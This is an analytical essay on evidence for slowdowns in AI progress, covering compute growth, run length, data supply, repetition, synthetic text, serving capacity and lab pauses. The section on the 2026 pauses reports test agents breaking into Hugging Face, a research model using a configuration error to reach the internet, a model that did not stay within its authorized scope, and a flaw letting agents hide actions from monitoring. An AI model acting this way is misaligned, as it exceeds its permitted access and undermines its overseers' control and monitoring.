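The number of chips, their speed and the length of the run determine the size of a training run. In Epoch AI's records since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69x a year, run length 1.53x and chip speed 1.41x. Their product is 3.6x, a little below the measured growth in training compute of 4.2x, because the records for many models are incomplete. If runs had not lengthened, training compute would have grown about 2.7x a year. To make up the difference, laboratories would have had to increase the number of chips per run by 2.6x a year instead of 1.69x.

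Run length can't keep growing at this rate. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that a very long run loses to one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. In a simple version of the argument, a laboratory needs a model by a fixed date and starts training L years before it. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of the run is proportional to:

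L · e^(−gL)

This is highest when L = 1/g. If algorithms improve 3x a year and the price-performance of hardware improves 1.35x a year, g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's updated estimate is also 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. The length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. If that trend continues, it will reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

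Under the formula, the best length for a training run would be about 17 months if algorithms improved only 1.5x a year. An algorithmic slowdown would therefore make longer runs worthwhile, which might keep training compute growing for a while.

Few public estimates of training compute exist for the closed models of 2026, and Epoch AI describes its data on such models as limited from early 2025 onward. Analysts usually estimate compute by multiplying model size by the amount of training text, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, utilization and running time. Laboratories that keep a model closed rarely publish any of these numbers. Reinforcement learning makes compute harder to estimate because it uses chips less efficiently than pre-training and generates many attempts at each task.

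A laboratory's total compute doesn't show how much it used for a particular training run. A tenth of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, running for three months at 30% of their peak speed, would perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. Half of OpenAI's chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ under the same conditions. Without knowing how many chips OpenAI assigned to a run, an outsider can't tell whether training compute grew fivefold or stayed the same.

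### The slowdown of 2018

Compute growth has slowed before without a stall in capability. Epoch AI examined models from 2010 to May 2024 that were among the ten largest by training compute at release. A trend with a break fitted the data much better than a single exponential. After the break, which Epoch AI dates to about 2018, training compute grew 4.2x a year, with a 90% interval from 3.6x to 4.9x. The estimate from data up to June 2020 alone is 6.9x a year.

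The exact figures depend on whether they include two unusual systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go. These systems used most of their training compute to simulate games. Epoch AI excluded them from its main estimate because they distort the trend. Including them lowers the later growth rate to 3.3x a year.

Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that early researchers used far less compute than was available, so they could scale up quickly by using more of the existing chips. In this account, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware beyond about 10²² FLOP. The timing of the break alone cannot confirm this explanation.

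Capability kept rising after 2018. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, and the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues detected no slowdown in algorithmic progress. Training compute was still growing very fast, at 4.2x a year. This overall rate also obscures a shift between types of model. Language models started well below the frontier, but the compute used to train the largest ones grew much faster than the overall trend until they caught up around 2020. Its growth then slowed to about 5x a year, with an interval from 3.1x to 7.3x.

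The slowdown also took years to detect. Epoch AI reported evidence of slower growth among large models in February 2022, about four years after the estimated break in the trend. Faster reporting of chip sales would help today, but final training runs are harder to measure than they were then.

### Longer lead times

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in an essay for Epoch AI that compute growth would soon slow because larger investments take longer to complete. They estimated the main constraint at each scale of investment.

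| Constraint | Laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Close to zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
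| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho concluded from these figures that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, though they use eight months in a caveat later in the essay. Investors who want to see returns before committing more money then have to wait longer at each step. OpenAI's compute stock was worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2x a year, which would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. They expected longer lead times to delay that cluster until around 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5x a year.

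So far, growth in spending on compute has sped up. OpenAI's reported cloud spending rose 2.4x in 2025, and its president testified that it would triple to $50 billion in 2026. Even allowing for higher rental prices, this doesn't look like the start of a slowdown. Anthropic's spending has grown even faster.

Three assumptions in the argument have held up poorly. Laboratories could sometimes rent existing data centers instead of waiting for new ones, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. Investors did not always wait for returns. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Some construction is running ahead of the essay's schedule. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but in Epoch AI's 2026 data it becomes the largest data center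 yet in January 2028, though perhaps before it is complete.

The longer-term forecast is still untested because most of the predicted delay falls after 2026, and the essay allowed for training compute to grow 5x a year for another year or two if laboratories gave training a larger share of their chips. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 suggests some slowing. If it means 12 gigawatts, power capacity would grow 2.5x a year from 2025, down from about 3x. Renting spare capacity can postpone the effect of lead times only while some is available.

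### Separating the causes of a compute slowdown

Rental prices for compute are the best starting point. If they fall as compute growth slows, customers or investors have probably become less willing to pay. If they rise, demand is growing faster than supply, and the cause is more likely to be a shortage of chips, power or buildings. The rise of roughly 30% in rental prices in 2026 points to limited supply. Other records can then narrow down the cause.

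| Cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Finance | Falling chip orders, higher interest rates on AI debt, cancelled projects that already had power and permits |
| Chip manufacturing | Longer delivery times while powered buildings stand empty |
| Memory | Memory prices rising faster than those of other parts, with finished processors waiting for memory |
| Power | Completed buildings and delivered chips waiting for a grid connection or generators |
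| Construction | Late buildings at sites where power and chips are ready |
| Reallocation | Normal growth in a laboratory's total compute but slower growth in research or training |

Finance was probably not the main limit in 2026. Investors lent $34.5 billion to fund more than a gigawatt of Google chips for Anthropic, including $4.5 billion without a guarantee from Broadcom. They charged 8.5% interest on the unguaranteed part and 5.75% on most of the rest, a gap that is partly due to the guaranteed lenders also being repaid first. A wider gap, suppliers refusing to give guarantees, or weaker revenue would be early warnings of tighter finance. However, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). The cloud companies are under more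 strain. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of five of them would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit. Factories could make enough of the processors themselves. Memory's share of AI chip component costs has also risen, from 52% in early 2024 to 63%. This could reflect a shortage, but newer chips also have more memory, so analysts would need prices per gigabyte to separate the two effects.

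A shortage of power or buildings would widen the gap between chips sold and chips in use. For the same sales, about 16 million H100 equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to enter service, and about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late in the year it took only weeks. That is evidence against a worsening delay at CoreWeave, but it is weak evidence about sites that lack a grid connection.

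Analysts need records for individual sites to distinguish power shortages from construction delays. A finished building with no cooling equipment running suggests missing power or chips, while an unfinished one beside a completed substation suggests a construction delay. Satellite images and permits can document both cases, but they cannot show whether a company has reallocated chips between training new models and answering customers' questions, because a data centre looks much the same from above in either use.

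## Evidence on the supply and quality of training data

There are fewer public records of training data than of chips. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often report how many tokens they trained on, but OpenAI and Google did not report this for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Training data also comes from several sources, which can run short at different times. A laboratory might use up the public web while it can still buy as many expert-written examples as it wants, or publishers might block access to plentiful text.

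| Supply | Indicators | Sign of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Tokens per training run against the estimated stock; passes over the same text | Datasets stop growing while compute grows; developers repeat more text |
| Text that publishers permit developers to use | Share of usable tokens on sites that bar AI crawlers; licence fees | Both rise |
| Expert-made examples | Spending on data; experts' rates | Rates rise faster than the number of examples |
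| Reinforcement-learning environments | Number per training run; price of a new one | Prices rise, or developers reuse old environments |

Analysts need prices as well as spending, because a data bill that doubles when experts charge twice as much pays for no extra data.

### The stock of public text

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later updated with figures for 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much text the indexed web contains. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, the average page at 7,000 bytes of plain text and the average token at 4 bytes. Multiplying these central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. Accounting for the uncertainty in each gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

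Much of this text is too poor to help a model. Based on filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of it, and that repeating the good text would make it up to five times as useful. Middle values give 510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 400 trillion effective tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* gives a similar estimate of 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

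The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset size had grown about 2.4x a year since 2010. At that rate, a fortyfold increase would take ln 40 / ln 2.4 ≈ 4.2 years, or until 2028. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a second projection, in which datasets grow with the square root of training compute. Their median date for using up the stock was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The median was about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on more text than is optimal for compute.

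Because demand grows so fast, the exhaustion date depends little on the size of the stock. If publishers withdrew half of the usable text, exhaustion would come only ln 2 / ln 2.4 ≈ 0.8 years sooner. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding social media and private messages would delay it by about a year and a half, but they doubt that developers could lawfully use most of that material. Publishers' restrictions could still do more harm than the 0.8-year figure implies if the publishers with the best text are the ones who withdraw it.

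### How the forecast has fared

At a growth rate of 2.4x a year, 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would become 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (Tramel, 2026) lists what developers of open-weight models have disclosed, and most of the figures below come from it. The last two come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

| Model | Date | Training tokens | Synthetic tokens, where known |
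|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | None |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 10 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 trillion | |
| Qwen 3 | May 2025 | 36 trillion | |
| Trinity Large | November 2025 | 17 trillion | Over 8 trillion |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Over 32 trillion | |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 2026 | 22 trillion | About 10 trillion |

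The record was ahead of the forecast in 2025 but then stopped rising, and by 2026 it was well behind. This could be an early sign of scarcity, since the record of 40 trillion tokens is already two fifths of the roughly 100 trillion that would be usable without repetition. But some developers were still expanding their training data. DeepSeek, for example, more than doubled its corpus from the 14.8 trillion tokens used for its previous model. Other developers may have preferred to spend their compute on reinforcement learning, and the closed laboratories may have gone well past 40 trillion tokens without announcing it.

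The figures are also not fully independent. About 70% of the corpus in *Motif 3* (2026) comes from collections that Nvidia published, so several developers may be drawing on much the same text. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts only the unique data points behind each model, so it measures demand on the stock of data better than a total that includes repeats.

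According to Data Stewards' *AI summer data winter*, the AI Index Report 2026 still cites projections that training data will run out between 2026 and 2032. The forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted, because 2026 is only the start of that range.

Villalobos and colleagues assumed about 20 tokens per parameter, which is too low for many recent models because they are mixtures of experts, which need more text. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, estimates that a very sparse model might need 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens. Under the older assumption, a run would need about twelve times as much compute before it used that much text.

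### What repetition can replace

Training on the same text again is the simplest substitute for new text. The usual formula treats U unique tokens, repeated R times after the first pass, as equivalent to this many fresh tokens:

D = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

R\* is a constant, fitted to experiments, that determines how quickly repetition loses its value. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that the formula implies a ceiling on the value of repeated text. With R\* at 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times and 40 passes are worth 14.9 times, while the ceiling is 16 times. This agrees with the original 2023 experiments, which *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes. In those experiments, repeating text for up to about four passes was almost as good as using new text,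 and the gains from further passes continued until about 16 and had ended by 40.

If training compute grows 5x a year and the need for text grows with the square root of compute, making four passes over the text instead of one would delay a shortage by only a little over a year and a half.

Later experiments are less encouraging about repeating data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models on only 200 million tokens and found that too many passes made the loss rise again. The formula cannot reproduce this rise, and the 2023 researchers had removed most runs of this kind before fitting the formula. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extrapolates that the four-pass rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on a compute-optimal amount of text. Larger models, and those trained on more text per parameter, should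 use fewer passes. If so, repetition will help frontier laboratories less than the older results suggested.

The number of passes is still a useful warning sign. Bryant (2026) calculates in *Practical Scaling Laws* that as data becomes more expensive, the cheapest training plan shifts towards smaller datasets and more passes. A developer who repeats more text every year is probably finding new text expensive, but may just be filtering more strictly and reusing the best text.

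### What synthetic text can replace

Synthetic text, once absent from training corpora, now makes up nearly half of the corpus in some open models. The K2-Horizon team reports that its models match or beat strong open models of similar size on coding and agentic tasks. This is good evidence that developers can build a capable model with this much synthetic text, but it doesn't show how the same model would have performed with 22 trillion tokens written by people.

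*From Data to Device* (2026) includes a more controlled comparison. Its researchers used the language model Qwen3-8B to rewrite 84 billion tokens of German text they had rated as educationally poor, in the style of textbooks and blogs. A 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on higher-quality original text, and clearly better than one trained on low-quality text.

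If that worked at frontier scale, rewriting could make much of the rejected 60% to 90% of the web usable, and the usable stock would grow by a factor of 2.5 to 10. But some of the improvement probably came from Qwen3-8B, which was itself trained on 36 trillion tokens. If so, rewriting is partly distillation and would help less at a laboratory whose models are already the most capable.

Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained repeatedly on text that models wrote from scratch produced increasingly uniform and unrealistic output. Mixing in human writing reduced the problem. Synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can discard wrong answers before training.

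### Is algorithmic progress mostly better data?

Data quality affects the diagnosis because the residual includes it. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better datasets. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the difference to Qwen3's dataset, which is larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks measure, with vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. On this view, a falling residual would more likely mean that laboratories were running out of ways to improve their data than that they were running out of algorithmic ideas.

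Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and the Qwen3 example does not separate the effect of better data from that of more data. As a cleaner test, he proposed training old and new architectures on old and new datasets with the same compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* did this with yearly recipes from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which selects pages with a classifier trained to predict which ones will improve a model. Models were scored on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the yearly gains compound over the six years to 12.0x for data, 3.7x for recipes and about 15x for both. If the separate gains are both measured from the 2019 baseline, Shapley averaging on a logarithmic scale attributes 72% of the joint gain to data and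 28% to recipes.

The researchers also tried all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at a lower budget, running each once. A model with additive fixed effects for recipe and dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores, so few of the new recipes seem to have needed new data to work.

This supports Millidge for small models on easy tests. At frontier scale the split could be quite different, for several reasons:

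- Small models have little capacity to waste, so careful filtering helps them more than it helps large ones.
- The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The ten tests hardly cover those subjects, and a different set of tests might rank the datasets differently.
- *Physics of Language Models* (2026) warns that differences between well-tuned architectures can almost vanish in models with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Such a model takes nearly 80 times as much compute as the largest runs in the crossing experiment, which may therefore have understated the value of newer recipes.
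- The experiment included no synthetic or expert-written data, which is central to Millidge's case, so it may have understated the value of data too.

Training speedruns, in which people compete to reach a set loss as quickly as possible, can't measure gains from better data because the contestants all train on the same text. So although Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* credits architecture with the largest share of progress in speedruns, this doesn't show that better data matters less.

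*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the historical gain from data selection at 3x or less, based on earlier literature, but leaves data out of its total because the figure is so uncertain. Readers discussing Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether the paper is evidence for or against his view. A co-author replied that the paper doesn't show that better data explains the rise in capabilities. The paper measures loss, and better data may improve a model's performance on tasks without changing its loss much.

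Comparing gains by subject would be a better test of the claim that laboratories tailor their data to benchmarks. The AI company Magic does something like this in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, which estimates efficiency gains in 167 domains and separates software and AI research from local news, world knowledge and law. A better optimizer should help in nearly every domain, so gains concentrated in the subjects a laboratory had targeted would more likely come from its data.

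### Expert examples and environments

Laboratories can't pay people to write enough text to replace the web as a source of training data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Expert-made data is still useful because a small amount can teach a model a particular skill.

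Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' purchases of outside data have risen over the past two years to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for compute. It also cites guesses that the companies use around 20% of their compute to generate data, so the purchases understate their total effort on data.

The supply of reinforcement learning environments may limit progress more than money does. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) described the number of useful environments as the limit on reinforcement learning at the time, but predicted that laboratories would build enough fairly soon. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several frontier laboratories, told Transformer that the work still depends heavily on scarce experts. To train models to resist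 prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads), his company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and there are few to hire. McIntyre has an interest in presenting environments as hard to make because he sells them, but his account fits Redwood's concern that human labour could slow reinforcement learning.

What limits the supply of training environments depends on who builds them. If people write most environments by hand, the supply grows only as fast as companies can hire. If models generate them, a laboratory can use compute to make more, so a shortage of environments becomes a shortage of compute. The share of a laboratory's environments that models generated would therefore be as informative as the total number.

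### Recognizing a data constraint

If human-written text ran short, progress should continue in fields where a computer can check answers, because laboratories can generate problems there and keep only the correct solutions. Progress should slow in fields such as legal judgement, where checking takes an expert. Extra pre-training compute should also achieve less. The equation from the Chinchilla study shows why:

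L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The symbols mean the same as in the 2024 study's equation. When the number of tokens, D, stops growing, more compute can only reduce the middle term. For a model with a trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, I used the constants that the Chinchilla researchers published. A tenfold increase in compute spent entirely on a larger model then lowers the loss about 60% as much as it would if the text could grow too. For a second tenfold increase, the figure is about 40%.

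Other causes can produce the same pattern. Reinforcement learning currently works best with automatic scoring, so a lack of better methods would hold back the same fields even if text were unlimited. Companies may also concentrate on code because customers pay for it. Human graders are slow and disagree with one another, so their scores can hide real gains in writing or judgement. Redwood Research notes that the weak returns to compute in very large pre-training runs could mean that good text had run out, or that even good text no longer helped much.

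Model performance also varies across fields where answers can be checked automatically. On Epoch AI's separate indices, GPT-6 Astra holds the record in mathematics with 170, but it scores 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Automatic checking is available in both fields, so it can't explain this difference, but the companies' choices of training environments and priorities might.

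The boundary between checkable and uncheckable skills is also moving. In 2025, *Slowdown After 2028* found no public evidence that reinforcement learning with automatic checks generalized far beyond competition mathematics and coding. The K2-Horizon team has since trained separate experts for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, using a verifier to score the results in each area. An analyst comparing the two groups of skills has to keep each group fixed, because skills that move from one to the other will distort both trends.

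*Slowdown After 2028* also suggests that this training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. It cites an experiment in which trained models did better than the original models with a few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. If this is right, progress would eventually slow in mathematics and coding too, which we would not expect from a shortage of human-written text alone.

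A laboratory could test for a text shortage more directly by withholding some of its data. It would train one model on its full corpus and another on a random half of it, repeating that half so that both runs used the same compute. If both models performed equally well, text would not yet be the binding constraint. If the model trained on half the data did clearly worse, fresh text would be worth paying for. The laboratory could run the same test on its training environments, which might run short before or after text does.

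### Could data limit automated AI research?

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, argues in Transformer that the need to collect data would slow this down. Research depends on skills such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has run. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC recorded and narrated their work, gathering enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. He expects delays like this to add several years.

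Tom Davidson of Forethought is more optimistic. He thinks AI research is one of the easier fields to generate data for, because programs can check code and the experts already work at the laboratories. He also expects researchers to find methods that learn from far fewer examples, since people show that it is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. This comparison slightly overstates how efficiently the teenager learns, because it leaves out about sixteen years of learning to see and move.

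The crossing experiment partly supports both sides. In a comment reported in the essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted that many past improvements in datasets are the kind that automated researchers could find by trying different filters and measuring the results. But most of those datasets are selected from the same web crawl, and better filters cannot improve a fixed collection indefinitely.

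A reader of Millidge's essay on LessWrong suggested that AI companies may not need a breakthrough in learning. They could instead keep finding valuable skills that their models lack and building the data and environments to teach them, with AI doing more and more of the work. The reader asked what it would cost to cover every major job as thoroughly as mathematics and coding are covered now, and how fast that cost would fall. Davidson is probably right if the cost of adding a field drops as models improve, but Reed's slower path is more likely if it stays tied to the hours of scarce experts.

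## Evidence on release, serving capacity and use

An AI company with enough chips, data and ideas can still appear to stall if its models are slow to reach users. After training a model, the company decides when to release it. It then needs enough chips to offer the model at a price customers will pay, and customers have to find productive uses for it.

| Delay | Indicators | Sign that the delay is growing |
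|---|---|---|
| From internal model to release | Time between releases; gap between the scores of internal and public models | Longer intervals while internal scores keep rising |
| From release to affordable supply | Rate limits (caps on each customer's use), prices, token volumes | Tighter limits or higher prices for the same model |
| From supply to productive use | Share of firms using AI, revenue, finished output | Use grows much faster than output |

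### From internal model to release

A growing delay before release makes public progress look slower, while a constant one only shifts the trend back in time. If internal capability grows at a steady rate g and d is the delay in years, then:

public growth = g × (1 − yearly change in d)

Suppose a laboratory's internal models improve at Epoch AI's rate of 14 ECI points a year, and its release delay grows from three months to six over a year. Its released models would improve by 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 points that year, so outsiders would see progress slow by a quarter. Once the delay stopped growing, released models would again improve by 14 points a year, but they would stay three months further behind the internal models than before.

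The gap between a company's internal and public models would directly show how far release lags development. Dividing the gap in points by the rate at which scores grow converts it to time, so a 7-point lead equals about six months. Outsiders rarely have the internal scores, and release intervals are a poor substitute because a long interval could result from caution, a failed training run or a decision to save several improvements for one release. A company may also block some of a model's skills before releasing it, so that tests of the public version understate what the company has built.

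Some companies publish partial internal measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. This suggests that the models available to OpenAI's staff kept improving through a summer of pauses. These figures don't measure the gap between internal and public models, because there are no matching figures for public models.

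### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped all work in its research clusters that let its frontier models execute code. According to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026), the company announced further measures on 18 August and linked them to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

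| Company | What it stopped | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold on 18 August, restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
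| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, reported shelved on 28 September |

These decisions were narrower than the headlines implied. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the restart date, and Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement on the length of the September pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved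 comes from press reports. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

The training pauses would be barely visible in a public capability series. OpenAI's two pauses of known length add up to 25 days. Even if each day of pause delayed the next release by a day, the loss at 14 points a year would be just under one ECI point, which is less than the usual scatter of record models around the trend. The record also kept rising after the pauses. GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 in Epoch AI's September figures, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by 11 November. That is well above the 169.9 that Epoch AI's earlier trend line gave for the end of the year.

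Shelving a release could have a much larger effect, at least on one company's series. If OpenAI's next public model came six months late, the company's public record would be flat for those six months and fall about 7 points behind the trend. The next release would probably make up most of the loss in one jump, because the company would have kept improving its models during the delay. If a technical limit had caused the flat period, there would be no better model waiting and so no jump. An analyst can apply this test only after the next release. Until then, the analyst can mark known release decisions on the chart and check whether the company's chips are still in use and whether its competitors have slowed too.

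Companies have a reason to describe a disappointing model as dangerous, so an announcement of restraint needs outside evidence, and there is some in this case. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The security problem was therefore real, though the review doesn't show how long a pause it justified.

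Restraint and technical limits partly overlap. OpenAI was apparently able to train GPT-6.1 Astra but not to make it reliably stay within its authorized scope. If that takes years to solve, a lack of control methods will have caused the delay, even though the model's capabilities kept growing.

Caution also continues to slow research after a pause ends. OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also reports that its documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved there from other projects. That would leave fewer people working on capabilities, which could later appear in a statistical decomposition as slower algorithmic progress.

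### Is demand for tokens outgrowing supply?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. These chips, about 3.4 million in total, made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

Running a model has two stages. The chips first read the whole prompt, and their arithmetic speed sets the pace. They then write the answer one token at a time, which depends mostly on how fast they can move data out of memory. Operators overlap the two stages for different customers, so the slower resource determines the total time. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a rack of 72 GB200 chips serving B requests at once would ideally need this many milliseconds:

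time = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B)

The first term is the arithmetic and the second is the movement of data. The chips spend most of the 869 milliseconds reading the model's weights from memory, which they have to do for each new token however many customers they are serving at once. Larger batches therefore produce more tokens per second until B reaches about 869, where arithmetic becomes the limit at around 670,000 tokens per second. Real hardware is slower, and Epoch AI settled on about 400,000 after calibrating this throughput model on 111 test runs and allowing for other techniques.

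Longer prompts reduce output sharply. To estimate demand, Epoch AI looked at software engineers, who are among the heaviest users. Some at Apple may reportedly spend $300 a day on tokens, while Meta's employees average around a million output tokens a day. If every engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at these rates, demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. Epoch AI estimates that demand grows around 10x a year and supply 3.4x, so the ratio of demand to supply grows about 2.9x a year. The last two columns below show when demand would overtake supply based on these figures.

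| Prompt length | Supply (output tokens per second) | Shortage if demand is high | Shortage if demand is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | After 1.5 years | After 4.3 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | After 5 months | After 3.2 years |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | Already | After 10 months |

Using all the world's chips instead of 40% would postpone each date by about ten months, but many of those chips are used for research or other kinds of AI. The range is too wide for a forecast, but it does suggest that a shortage would affect agents working through long documents or codebases well before it affected people asking short questions.

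The growth in demand is the weakest part of the estimate. Heffernan (2026), in *Industrialising Intelligence*, a commentary that promotes a software company, collects Google's announced monthly token totals: 9.7 trillion in May 2024, 480 trillion a year later and 3,200 trillion in May 2026. Annual growth therefore fell from about 50x to under 7x, still about twice the growth in supply but below Epoch AI's 10x. Tokens also differ in how much computation they need. Heffernan cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that more than 85% of agents' tokens on the platform OpenRouter come from cached prompts, text that the model has already processed and can reuse with little computation. A shift towards agents can thus raise the token count much faster than the computation required.

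Token volume is also a poor measure of demand when chips are short, because it can grow only as fast as capacity and efficiency allow. An analyst watching volume alone might conclude that customers had lost interest, while prices and usage limits would show that they had not. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has reduced quotas at peak hours and offered incentives for use at other times, as a company short of chips would do.

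Prices are hard to interpret because the cost of a given level of performance falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it falls 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level. The average price across all models could keep falling during a severe shortage as customers moved to smaller models. The price of one unchanged model, or of the best model on sale, is a better indicator of a shortage.

### The growth of agentic serving capacity

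In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6x, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x, comparing all the AI chips sold by mid-2025 with all those sold by mid-2026. The 4.6x figure uses an index that includes memory, which Li describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Memory matters because long conversations can fill a chip's fast memory and force operators to move data to slower storage, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

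*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the estimate, reports that the total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6x in a year, with a 90% range of 4.2x to 5.1x. This index of agentic capacity measures how many requests a chip could serve at once if each request had 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process. By this measure, one GB300 has the capacity of eight H200s, an earlier Nvidia chip. The Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, accounts for 73% of the world's agentic capacity but only half of its peak arithmetic speed.

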